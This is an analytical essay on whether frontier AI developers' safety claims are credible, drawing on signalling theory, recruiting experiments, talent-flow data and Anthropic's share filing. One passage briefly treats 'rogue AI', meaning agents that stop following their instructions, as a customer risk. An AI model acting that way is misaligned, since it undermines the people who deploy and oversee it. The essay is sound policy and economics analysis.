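# When a reputation for safety pays: private returns and the credibility of AI developers' safety claims

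## What makes a safety claim believable?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. All of them say that they take care to prevent their models from doing harm. A safety claim is any statement or pledge of that sort, such as a set of published principles, a promise to test a model before releasing it, or a press release about a new safeguard. Some run to book length. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card (a document on a model's abilities, tests and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public because of its skill at breaking into computer systems. Anthropic instead gave access to a chosen group of technology partners so that defenders could prepare.

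A system card has several audiences. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) lists AI workers, competitors, consumers and regulators, who each read the same signal from a different position. Investors surely belong on the list too. The same system card can reassure a regulator, attract an engineer and impress a corporate buyer, since a model too dangerous to release must be capable. A developer's reputational return is what it gains from these audiences by being thought safe, whether labour, money or official goodwill. A developer engages in safety branding when it steadily makes safety claims to set itself apart from its rivals.

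None of these audiences can directly observe how careful a developer is. The developer has the model first, runs most of the tests and decides which results to publish. Rosenstock expects AI developers to know more than users and other outsiders in almost every case. The newest knowledge, Rosenstock adds, builds up inside companies, so outsiders depend on them even to interpret what they see. After a year without trouble, a customer still can't tell whether the precautions worked or were never needed. Economists call such a product a credence good, meaning that buyers can't judge its quality even after using it.

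The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written for that year's Nobel prize in economics, summarises George Akerlof's argument that when car buyers can't tell good cars from bad, sellers of bad cars may crowd out sellers of good ones. Similarly, if nobody can tell a careful AI developer from a careless one, the careful developer pays for its care and earns nothing extra for it.

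### Sincere and insincere developers

Outsiders want to know, among other things, whether a developer means what it says. A sincere developer would make real sacrifices for safety even if nobody were watching. For example, it would delay a launch over a flaw that no customer or journalist would ever find, while an insincere developer would not. This definition relies on unobserved conduct because both kinds of developer might delay a launch when the press is watching and they could win praise for it.

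Sincerity in this sense is different from safety, since a sincere developer may be incompetent and an insincere one may be careful because it fears lawsuits. Real companies also don't divide neatly into two types. Rosenstock points out that the people who draft a company's ethical principles may be honestly reporting their own intentions, but if nothing inside the firm or in its market holds it to those intentions, the document is useless as a guide to what the company will do. Companies also change as founders leave, investors arrive and rivals catch up. It is probably more accurate to think of sincerity as the amount of profit a company would give up, unobserved, in a given year, and to treat the two types as a simplification that keeps the arguments short.

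Critics use the term "safety-washing", modelled on "greenwashing", for misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that a company gives safety high priority. The term covers outright lies, but most of the tactics that critics list are subtler, and a company with mixed motives could use them without anyone in it lying. For example, it can pick whichever idea of safety is convenient, or call its chatbot "safe" when it means polite. It can also set up a safety team, show the team to journalists and give it little power.

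### When talk alone is informative

Most safety claims are close to what game theorists call cheap talk, a statement the speaker can make just as easily whether it is true or false. Such statements can still be believable. Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) gives the example of Sally, who knows her own ability, and a firm that must put her in either a demanding job or an undemanding one. She would be bored in the undemanding job if she is able and overwhelmed in the demanding one if she isn't. She therefore tells the firm the truth, and the firm believes her because a mistake would hurt her as well. In a second version, the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. She would then claim to be able even if she weren't, so the firm learns nothing from her claim.

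A general claim to be careful looks much more like the second version of the story, because a developer wants the regulator to think it careful whether or not it is. Wolitzky (2024) states in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes, that in games where the speaker always wants the same one of two responses, the listener learns nothing from talk in any equilibrium. An equilibrium is a state in which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone.

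*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies the case between full agreement and none, where the speaker wants to exaggerate, but only somewhat. Suppose, using numbers from Wolitzky's notes, that a model's true reliability is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and its developer wants a customer to believe it is 3/16 higher. That is enough to help sales without tempting the customer to put the model in charge of something it will wreck. If the customer believed exact reports, a developer whose model has a reliability of 0 would report 1/4, because 1/4 is closer than 0 to the 3/16 it wants the customer to believe. The customer knows this and stops believing exact reports.

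Two vague words may still work. The developer at 1/4 wants a belief of 7/16. If "weak" makes the customer guess close to 1/4 and "strong" makes the customer guess close to 3/4, the developer will honestly say "weak", because that guess is closer to 7/16. But if all four grades are equally common, the guesses fall to 1/8 and 5/8, so the developer will say "strong" instead and even the two words stop working. Sobel and Crawford proved that the speaker in their model always reveals only a range that contains the truth. They also showed that, under some further assumptions, talk can be more informative when the two parties' interests are closer.

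So the audience for a safety claim has some reason to ask how much the developer would lose if the claim were false but believed. A developer that warns a hospital not to use its model to read X-rays is probably telling the truth, because a failure there would hurt them both. Comparisons can also be credible. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller wants a sale but doesn't care which good it sells, so it has no reason to lie about which is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same logic, a developer could credibly say which of its own models is riskier, at least while it earns about the same on each, but this logic doesn't support a general claim such as "we are careful."

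*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk to verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can stay silent but cannot lie. A test result that outsiders can reproduce is near verifiable disclosure, while a mission statement is near cheap talk.

### Why the cost of a signal must differ

When words can't make a safety claim believable, the right kind of action may. A signal, in the broad sense, is any observable act or statement from which others infer something they cannot see. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard account of how costly signals work.

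Spence imagines an employer who can't tell two groups of applicants apart. The less able are worth 1 to the employer and the more able are worth 2. Applicants can buy education, which in this model teaches them nothing useful. An amount *y* of education costs the less able *y*, in effort as well as money, and the more able only *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting the education raises an applicant's pay by 1, so the more able get it, at a cost of 0.75, and the less able don't, because it would cost them 1.5. The employer then finds that the educated workers are worth 2 and the others 1, and has no reason to change the wages. Any requirement between 1 and 2 gives the same result.

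Economists call this outcome separation. Only the better type sends the signal, so the signal identifies that type. In the case of safety, only sincere developers make the claim. The opposite is pooling, where both types make the claim and the audience learns nothing new. The gap between *y* and *y*/2 makes separation possible, because the signal must cost less for the type it is meant to reveal. This requirement is known in textbooks as the single-crossing property (e.g. Rasmusen 2005, *Signalling*).

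A signal is informative only if its cost differs between the groups, a condition that the common summary "costly signals are credible" leaves out. If both groups in Spence's example faced the same cost, the employer could never learn anything from education, however expensive it was, because any amount worth buying for one group would be worth buying for the other. Even when costs differ, both groups can end up choosing the same amount of education (pooling). Suppose half the applicants are less able, and the employer pays 1.5 (the average worth) to anyone with 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone without. Everyone buys the 0.4 units, because the raise of 0.5 more than covers the cost for both groups. Spence remarks that such a job requirement can be stable while conveying no information. The same can happen with published safety policies. If every developer has one, a developer without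 one looks reckless, so they all keep publishing, and an outsider can't tell from the publication which of them means it.

The proof must also be more demanding when a good reputation brings a larger reward. Suppose the abler applicants are worth 3 instead of 2, so that 1.5 units of education now bring a raise of 2. The less able would then come out 0.5 ahead by getting the education too, so it no longer separates the two types unless the employer demands more than 2 units. Rasmusen finds the same effect in a version of the game where applicants choose only whether to take a fixed course of education. The two types can separate when able workers are worth 5.5, but not when they are worth 12.

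The net cost of a claim is what it costs a developer to make, minus the reputational returns it brings. In Spence's original numbers, the net cost of education is 0.5 for less able workers and minus 0.25 for more able ones. A safety claim can separate sincere developers from insincere ones only if its net cost is below zero for sincere developers and above zero for insincere ones.

Safety presumably costs a sincere developer less because it wanted much of the safety anyway. If it would have run a testing programme in private, running the programme in public adds little expense, whereas an insincere developer bears the whole expense. That seems a reasonable counterpart to *y*/2, but it covers only measures that a sincere developer values, since a form that neither kind of developer thinks useful costs both the same to fill in.

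Other parts of Spence's model apply less well to safety claims. His employer learns what each worker is worth some time after hiring, and this feedback keeps the employer's beliefs consistent with the facts. Buyers of a credence good get almost no such feedback, so they could hold a mistaken belief about what a safety claim means for years without seeing any evidence against it. Spence also chose a market with many senders who seldom return, so that none of them has a reputation to protect. Frontier developers do have one, because they are few and make claims constantly.

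### Four ways of paying for a signal

Spence's applicants pay for their education before they are hired, and they can't get the money back. Political scientists who study threats between states have looked at other arrangements. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) distinguishes four kinds of costly signal by whether the sender bears the cost when it sends the signal or later, and whether the amount depends on the sender keeping its word.

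A sunk cost is one the sender bears now and cannot recover. An instalment cost comes later, but the sender must bear it whatever it does. When a state builds a military base to show that it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is a series of instalments. A sender with tied hands bears a cost only if it breaks its word, as when a leader makes a public vow and would be humiliated by backing down. A reducible cost is one the sender bears now but can offset later by doing what it promised. Quek's example is a person who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. Packing takes effort, but moving out would require it anyway, so the effort is wasted only if the person stays.

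*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds to AI. Its cases include the release of large language models, with Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude as one example. The table sets CSET's examples beside the results of an experiment Quek ran in December 2017. Quek asked 1,707 American adults to read about a country that threatens war over territory, and varied the threat's cost to that country on a scale from 0 to 10. Participants then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

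| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | CSET's examples for AI | Mean rating at a cost of 0, 2 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Large investments in test facilities; licensing requirements | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Reducible cost | Now, with an offset if it keeps its word | Investment in more interpretable models | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Sustained verification of AI systems; accounting for chips in data centres | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
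| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test and evaluate models | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |

Of the four types of signal, only reducible costs made the threat more believable than a free signal did when the cost was low. For instalment costs, even the expensive signal did not differ reliably from the free one. Quek suspects that people discount future payments, and a sender can also stop paying instalments. This result should interest anyone weighing a promise to spend on safety every year.

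Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. A cost of zero means the same thing under all four headings, yet its ratings run from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording of the scenario alone changed the ratings by more than a high sunk cost did (0.85). The experiment also measured what laypeople find convincing in an imaginary crisis, which may not be what separates honest senders from bluffers.

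CSET's definition of a costly signal is narrower than its list: a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. This fits tied hands well but doesn't really fit a test facility, which costs a developer the same whether or not it later ignores the results. The difference matters because backing down hurts a developer only if somebody notices, which is a large assumption in a market for a credence good. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also warns that companies may not count the costs as a government would.

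### When the signal pays for itself

Quek had armies and border disputes in mind, but a company can recover its money in another way, through its reputation. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on outside testing of a new model (the figures are invented). On its own, this is a sunk cost. If news of the testing brings in good recruits, a few cautious corporate customers and a friendlier hearing from a ministry, worth $8 million altogether, the net cost falls to $2 million and the sunk cost becomes something like a reducible one. If the return is $12 million, the testing makes a profit, and a developer with no interest in safety would pay for it too.

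Industry observers already see the commercial side of safety claims. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, a business commentary, argues that the way Anthropic justifies its actions sets it apart, and that these justifications "both give the cynics their fuel and Anthropic its magic".

Whether the returns spoil the signal depends on whether a developer must keep its promise to collect them. In Quek's definition of a reducible cost, the sender recovers the cost by keeping its promise. But a reputation starts to pay as soon as the audience believes the promise, which may be years before anyone can check it. If customers could see whether the developer acted on what the testers found, a developer that ignored the findings would get nothing back, and the cost would be reducible in Quek's sense. If customers can see only that testing took place, developers that act on the findings and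 developers that ignore them both collect the $12 million, so the return subsidizes making the claim. Spence foresaw something similar for education, which he thought might stop working as a signal if it were so productive, relative to its cost, that everyone invested heavily in it.

A safety claim can be both profitable and credible. Rasmusen notes that a signal can separate better types from worse ones even when it costs the better type nothing or benefits it, so long as it costs the worse type something. To show that Anthropic's reputation for safety is undeserved, a critic would therefore have to show not only that Anthropic gains from it, but also that a developer that didn't care about safety could have earned the same reputation at a profit.

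Rosenstock uses "beneficence signaling" for all the ways in which AI developers convey, intentionally or not, that their technology and methods are good for society. Her practical test of a signal's believability is how fakeable it is, meaning how hard it would be to send successfully without doing the thing it stands for. A gazelle's high leap in front of a predator is hard to fake because a slow gazelle can't do it. The bright colours of a poisonous frog are easier to fake, and some harmless frogs have them. Rosenstock doubts that anyone can detect an intention directly, and regards a signal's cost and the difficulty of faking it as two descriptions of the same safeguard.

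By this test a safety team is a mixed signal. Any rich company can hire one and present it to journalists. The power to stop a launch is much harder to fake, but outsiders seldom see it used. Rosenstock expects a signal to lose its meaning once people offer a reward for it that is separable from its content, because reward-seekers will then supply the signal without the content. Reputational returns are such a reward when they go to the visible part of a safety effort. How much outsiders can still learn from a safety claim depends on how large those returns are and on whether an insincere developer can collect as much of them as a sincere one. If it can collect more, a safety claim would be a sign of insincerity.

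## How much does a reputation for safety help a developer recruit?

A researcher who worries about what AI might do will presumably prefer, at equal pay, to work for a developer that seems careful. Economists treat that carefulness like any other benefit of a job. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a rival offers a researcher $1 million a year, and the researcher would give up $200,000 of it to work somewhere careful. A developer with a reputation for safety can then hire that researcher for anything above $800,000. If it matches the rival's $1 million instead, the researcher is more likely to accept and less likely to leave later.

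The $200,000 depends on what the researcher believes when signing, so an insincere developer with a good reputation gets it too. But an employee, unlike a customer, sees much of what happens inside the company, and may leave or ask for more money if the belief turns out to be wrong. A reputation for safety also changes who applies, and an insincere developer may value those applicants less than a sincere one does.

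No published experiment seems to have measured how strong this preference is when the employer is an AI developer. Economists have run experiments with other employers, mostly on corporate social responsibility, which means what companies do for society beyond their legal duties.

### What workers give up for a good employer

Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, ran two experiments on people who didn't know they were in a study. In the first, Burbano posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, and offered a one-minute task interpreting an image. While applicants waited to hear whether they qualified, most saw a message about the company's gifts to charity, and a control group did not. The 434 workers in the final sample then marked which payments between 0 and 30 cents they would accept. They had a reason to answer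 honestly, because Burbano then drew the payment at random and gave the task only to workers who had said they would accept that amount.

The control group wanted 15.8 cents on average and the others wanted 14.0, about 11% less. This difference was significant only at the lenient 10% level. The effect was much clearer among workers with perfect ratings from past employers, who asked for about 7 cents more than other workers when they didn't get the message but gave up about 6 of those 7 cents when they did.

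In the second experiment, a real start-up advertised two data-entry jobs on Elance, a site where freelancers bid for larger pieces of work. Applicants who read a short message about social responsibility bid $73.10 on average, 44% less than the $130.59 average for the rest. This result should be read cautiously because only 79 people took part and a few very high bids in the control group account for part of the gap. When Burbano dropped the top and bottom 2% of bids and adjusted for applicants' backgrounds, the gap shrank from about $57 to $33. The message also promised customers excellent service, so some of the effect may be unrelated to social responsibility.

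The start-up's message described only an aspiration to have a "positive impact on the broader community" and gave no example of anything the company had done. It was almost pure cheap talk, yet applicants lowered their bids after reading it. If engineers respond to safety claims in the same way, an insincere developer can get the same benefit by posting a statement on its website.

Workers in the first experiment seem to have taken the charity message partly as information about how the company would treat them. Those who saw it as a sign of fair treatment asked for about 4 cents less than those who didn't, although this correlation may have other causes. Even a purely selfish worker would respond to such a sign. Similarly, a reputation for safety may attract engineers who don't worry about AI but expect a careful company to be a decent employer.

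Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, looked at how many people apply. They set up a real data-entry company, HHL Solutions, and advertised for staff on Craigslist in 12 American cities, using the same short advertisement for everyone. More than 1,100 job seekers took part, and each received an email offering either $11 or $15 an hour. Some emails, chosen at random, also had four sentences explaining that the company worked for charities and charged them only its costs.

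The four sentences raised the number of applicants by about 25%. The paper's abstract describes this as comparable to the effect of a 36% raise, which slightly overstates it. Raising pay from $11 to $15 (36%) increased applications by about 32%, so the sentences had roughly three-quarters of that effect.

The sentences also attracted faster, more accurate workers. Hedblom and colleagues estimate that these recruits' work cost about 25% less per unit. On that estimate, a company with more than 411 such workers could spend $1 million a year on social responsibility and make a profit from the better recruits alone. That gives a company a reason to spend the money even if it has no interest in charity.

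Unlike an applicant for a data-entry job, who may have only one offer, a leading AI researcher may have several at once. Briscese, Feltovich and Slonim (2021), in *Who Benefits from Corporate Social Responsibility?*, studied competing offers in a laboratory. Participants playing firms offered a wage and, in some sessions, a share of their profits for charity. In one version, a participant playing a worker chose between offers from two firms. Raising the wage was up to five times as effective at winning the worker as raising the charity share. Firms that could give to charity also tended to offer lower wages, which kept their profits about the same and left workers with less money. Supporting a good cause may therefore still pay for itself when employers compete, but mainly when the wages offered are already close.

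The amount of money at stake might also matter. Burbano's workers gave up cents or tens of dollars, so it would be rash to infer that an engineer would give up 44% of a $10 million package. Briscese and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Imas in which people were willing to work for charity when little money was at stake but not when a lot was. Briscese and colleagues found no such pattern in their own data.

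### When staff doubt the motive

A company's good works can also change how people behave after they join. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) employed more than 1,500 workers and found that 24% more of them shirked their main duties when the company used a social-responsibility message. In an earlier version of the paper, the figure was 20%, from more than 3,000 workers. They attribute the effect to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done good in one way allow themselves to behave badly in another.

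Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, found the opposite. They paid people to make market research calls and secretly owned the phone numbers, so they knew which calls had taken place. Workers who had read about the employer's social responsibility misreported 0.65 fewer calls out of five. Burbano and Chiles also point out that List and Momeni found a significant effect only when the message said the company's donation was made "on behalf of all workers", which practically credits the workers with the donation.

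The direction of the effect may depend on what workers believe about the employer's motives. In a survey that accompanied their experiment, Burbano and Chiles found that the message made people less willing to lie to their employer only if they believed that the employer was doing good. In a field experiment, Cassar and Meier (2021), *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well*, found that using charitable giving to get more effort out of workers can backfire. The damage was worse when the donation depended on performance, which made the employer's purpose obvious, and among workers who didn't care about the cause.

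This probably limits how much a developer can use safety branding to recruit. If every job advertisement emphasizes the company's safety work, staff have some reason to suspect that the company does that work in order to recruit.

Recruits may not learn anything true about a company from its good works. *Corporate Social Responsibility as a Signal in the Labor Market* (Dadon, Villeval and Zultan, 2024) models two kinds of employer. Pro-social employers like both giving to charity and helping their staff. Selfish employers never help their staff but may give to charity for show. Workers can see the donation before they accept a job, but they find out about the help only if they need it.

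Suppose that a third of employers are pro-social, and that a worker has a 25% chance of a mishap that wipes out all earnings unless the employer steps in, which only a pro-social employer would do. If no selfish employer donates, the worker can be sure that a donor is pro-social, and will accept 25% less pay from a donor than from a non-donor. If half of the selfish employers donate, a donor has a 50% chance of being pro-social, and the acceptable pay cut falls to 14%. If all of them donate, the worker learns nothing from a donation but would still accept 10% less from a donor, because an employer that didn't donate would look selfish. A claim can therefore lower the wages an employer has to pay even when every employer makes the same claim.

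Dadon and colleagues tested this in a laboratory and found that the model's assumption did not hold. Participants who donated as employers were no more likely to help a worker after a mishap, and the risk of a mishap did not make workers significantly more responsive to donations. An exploratory analysis found the predicted pattern among men but not among women, but this result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The workers in Burbano's study took charity as a sign of fair treatment, which would have been a mistaken inference about these employers.

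### Who hires from whom

For AI developers, most of the evidence is counts of who moved where. Zeki Data, a British data company, used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at 10 companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's finding that Anthropic hired 22 such people in 2025 for each one who left. Anthropic was also the most common destination for people leaving Google DeepMind. Over the previous 12 months, 25% of them went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

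Anthropic already had this lead in 2025. In *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, Nolan (2025) reported data from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, showing that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. The table shows Zeki's figures alongside SignalFire's retention rates for people who had joined in the previous two years. The fourth column is calculated from Zeki's growth rates.

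| Developer | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) | Hires per departure if 10% of staff left each year | Retention rate, 2025 (SignalFire) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 16.2 | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 10.7 | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | – | – | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 3.7 | 78% |

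Growth alone raises the ratio of hires to departures. If every developer lost 10% of its staff each year, one with 100 staff and Anthropic's growth rate would lose 10 people and have to hire 162, a ratio of about 16 to 1. At DeepMind's growth rate, it would hire only 37. Growth could therefore produce much of the gap between Anthropic and DeepMind. It can't explain the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, because OpenAI's growth would imply a ratio of almost 11 to 1, and its actual ratio was 5.7 to 1. This is a rough check because the growth rates are averages over several years, but people seem to have left Anthropic less often.

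SignalFire's retention rates are also higher for Anthropic than for OpenAI. However, DeepMind was only two percentage points behind Anthropic, which is hard to explain if a reputation for safety is the main reason people stay. DeepMind reportedly bound some researchers with non-compete clauses of six to 12 months, which may have helped it keep staff.

Anthropic's own recruiters credit the company's mission with helping it recruit. SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) is an interview with Nick Lewis, who led recruiting for Anthropic's go-to-market roles (sales and related work). Lewis said that Anthropic turns away even top candidates who don't share its mission, and that every candidate has an interview about culture and values. The article reports that 88% of people offered a technical role accepted, as did 95% of those offered a go-to-market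 role.

SignalFire and the recruiter both had reasons to favor this explanation, since SignalFire is an investor that wrote the article as advice for start-ups, and a recruiter's job is to make the company attractive. The article gives no acceptance rates for rival developers. The culture interview should also raise the acceptance rate, because it removes lukewarm candidates before they get an offer. And if concern about AI safety were the main reason candidates accepted, one might expect technical staff to accept at a higher rate than salespeople, but salespeople accepted at the higher rate.

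Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, describes an unusual benefit for employees other than the co-founders. They will receive Class E shares, which carry votes on certain limited matters but no economic rights. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects most of the directors. A vote without economic rights is valuable only to someone who cares how the company behaves, so it should appeal most to people who joined for the mission. A recruiter would emphasize Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety, but Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays it down.

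### Other reasons to join Anthropic

Share value is probably the most serious rival explanation. Three current and two former DeepMind employees told Nolan in 2026 that people were leaving because of cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of owning shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Safety was not among the reasons they gave. Anthropic's shares had done well. Mowshowitz attributes a reported loss of $80 billion to the rise in the company's own stock, which forced it to revalue its notes. An engineer who expected that rise had a good reason to join, regardless of their views on safety.

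According to Nolan's 2025 article, Anthropic's Claude models had also become a favourite with software developers, and staff spoke well of the company's flexible working and the freedom it gave researchers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, so many people at OpenAI presumably had friends there, which may account for some of the 8-to-1 flow.

Anthropic's hiring in the third quarter of 2026 might separate the effect of model quality on recruiting from that of a reputation for safety. In Mowshowitz's view, Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' then. If hiring fell while its reputation for safety stayed the same, quality was probably the bigger draw. Zeki's ratio for Anthropic covers 2025, so it can't show whether hiring fell in that quarter.

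These explanations partly overlap with the safety one. Anthropic's reputation may have attracted early researchers, who then built the models that made the shares valuable. Some of the shares' appeal to recruits would then be an indirect return on the reputation, and an analysis that subtracted the effects of share value and model quality would understate the reputation's value.

Meta and OpenAI have recruited well without the same reputation for safety. Meta attracted nearly as many of DeepMind's leavers as Anthropic did. Parekh recounts in *AI*, a 2026 newsletter post, that Meta offered nine-figure signing packages in the summer of 2025. By that October, OpenAI had hired about 630 former Meta employees, who made up roughly a fifth of its staff. OpenAI also appeals to a mission of its own. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told researchers that "missionaries will beat mercenaries" while Meta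 was trying to hire them away.

The chip maker Nvidia reported staff turnover of 2.5% in its 2025 fiscal year, against about 16% for its industry. Parekh credits Nvidia's missionary culture, but the company doesn't sell itself on AI safety, and the enormous rise in its share price may also have encouraged staff to stay.

If Anthropic hires equally good people for less than Meta pays, the difference in pay would be a fair measure of what Anthropic's reputation is worth. Making that comparison would require data on the offers candidates turned down as well as those they accepted, and companies seldom publish either.

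DeepMind's recent history suggests that researchers care about more than money. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that the lab's hiring worsened as it tightened its rules on publishing research. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 had expected a research lab and then had to build products for Google. This supports the idea that a mission attracts staff, but the mission here was open-ended science rather than safety.

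The best individual example of a reputation for safety helping a developer recruit is Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, complaining about its priorities, and took an almost identical job at Anthropic. Since the job hardly changed, he presumably moved because of the employer. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, argued from this move that a developer's commitment to safety might become an important factor in hiring. But Leike led safety research, unlike most people who build AI models, so they may not choose employers for the same reason.

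On this evidence, a reputation for safety probably gives Anthropic a real advantage in recruiting researchers who already worry about AI. With everyone else, the advantage is likely modest and could be close to zero.

### Recruits who come for the money

Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expressed concern about new staff who come for the money rather than the mission. The report relies on one unnamed source, but it is plausible because signalling theory predicts this problem.

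When Anthropic was small and its shares were of doubtful value, joining it probably meant giving something up, so a candidate's willingness to join was some evidence that they cared about safety. When joining pays as well as any alternative, people who don't care about safety will apply too, and they can also say the right things in a culture interview. This is Spence's problem again, except that the trait hidden from the employer is now the applicant's motives.

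Hedblom and colleagues found that higher pay and good works complement each other in hiring, so a rich company doesn't have to choose between them. However, the study measured how fast and accurately people entered data, which doesn't show whether a company would attract staff willing to object to a dangerous launch.

### How to measure the effect

A developer could adapt the HHL Solutions experiment. A recruiter would email several thousand engineers about a job without naming the employer, since engineers already have opinions about Anthropic and Meta. The emails would vary at random in the pay offered and in one added paragraph. Some engineers would get no added paragraph, and some would get a general statement that the company takes safety seriously. A third group would read about something costly that an outsider could check, such as a delayed launch. The rest would read about another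 attraction, such as the freedom to publish, to test whether any appealing paragraph brings in more replies. Every statement would have to be true of the employer, as HHL's were.

The variation in pay would let the researchers express the value of each paragraph in dollars. If the general statement did as well as the checkable one, an insincere developer could get the same recruits with the general statement alone.

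The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose 20% of engineers normally reply and a safety paragraph raises this to 25%, the same proportional increase that the charity sentences produced in HHL's applications. The researchers would then need about 1,100 engineers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Four groups would require about 4,400 people, roughly a fifth as many as Zeki tracks.

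Replying to an email is also much easier than turning down a rival's offer. The best evidence on how people choose between offers is probably in the developers' own files, which should show which offer each candidate with two accepted and often how much the other developer would have paid. Researchers with access could compare these choices shortly before and after news that changed a developer's reputation for safety, as long as its share value and models didn't change at the same time.

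## Do customers and investors pay for safety?

In its October 2026 share filing, Anthropic told investors that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract businesses and that safety lapses could hurt the company disproportionately. Both statements appear in the risk factors section, where a company lists what could go wrong for shareholders.

Lawyers write risk factors mainly to protect the company from lawsuits. Shareholders who lose money may sue over a risk that the company left out, but they have little reason to sue over an unnecessary warning, so the lists grow long. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's risk factors ran to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. Adding one more warning to a list that long does the company little harm. A warning that the company could lose its good reputation also flatters it, because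 it implies that the company has one.

The warning is still some evidence of a reputational return. Anthropic's managers know their customers and would take a legal risk by describing a reason for buying that they knew customers didn't have, so they probably believe that safety brings in business. But the warning doesn't show how large the return is, because "may" would be true whether the reputation had won 1% of the customers or half of them.

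The remark about lapses doesn't measure a gain either. A developer could lose customers over a scandal even if its clean record hadn't attracted them. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) notes a further warning that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could hurt Anthropic even if its own models were not the cause. If customers judge the industry as a whole, a developer shares the benefit of its care with its rivals and bears some of the harm from their carelessness.

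### What a business buyer means by safety

A company that asks for a "safe" model usually wants one that gives reliable answers, keeps the company's data confidential, resists hackers and doesn't get the company into legal trouble. These features protect the buyer, whereas preventing a catastrophe, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, protects everyone, including people who have never bought anything from the developer.

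This difference greatly affects what a buyer will pay. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a precaution costs a developer $5 million and lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in a million. The precaution is worth $10 million to the world, so the developer ought to take it. A large customer that would bear a ten-thousandth of the damage gains only $1,000 from the precaution, and gains that much even if it buys from another developer. The same customer would gain $100,000 from a precaution that cut its risk of a $10 million data leak by one percentage point, but only if it bought from the developer that took the precaution.

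Developers don't bear the full cost of a catastrophe either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover one. Other people bear any loss beyond what a developer and its insurers can pay. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. Such filings are legally meant to cover risks to investors, and markets have roughly the same focus, because harm to other people affects investors only through lawsuits, regulation or lost sales.

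The two kinds of safety overlap, because an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) that stops following its instructions may do its first damage inside the customer's systems. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes treats "rogue AI" as an operational risk that grows as agents get more autonomy and access. Customers will therefore pay for some of the research on keeping agents under control, and probably for more as they give agents more work.

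Safety can also conflict with what customers want. Keeping records of what customers ask a model to do helps a developer catch misuse, but many customers would rather the developer kept no records.

### What buyers say

The survey result most favourable to safety comes from a 2024 survey by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Asked why they had switched models, 46% of organisations named security and safety, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% expanded capabilities (quoted in Willison, 2024). Security and safety led by only two points, and the category combines protection from hackers with everything else that people call safety. Managers were also explaining their own decisions, and may have thought security sounded like a better reason than price. In the same passage, Menlo linked the doubling of Anthropic's market share that year to companies that left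 GPT-4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when Sonnet became the state of the art.

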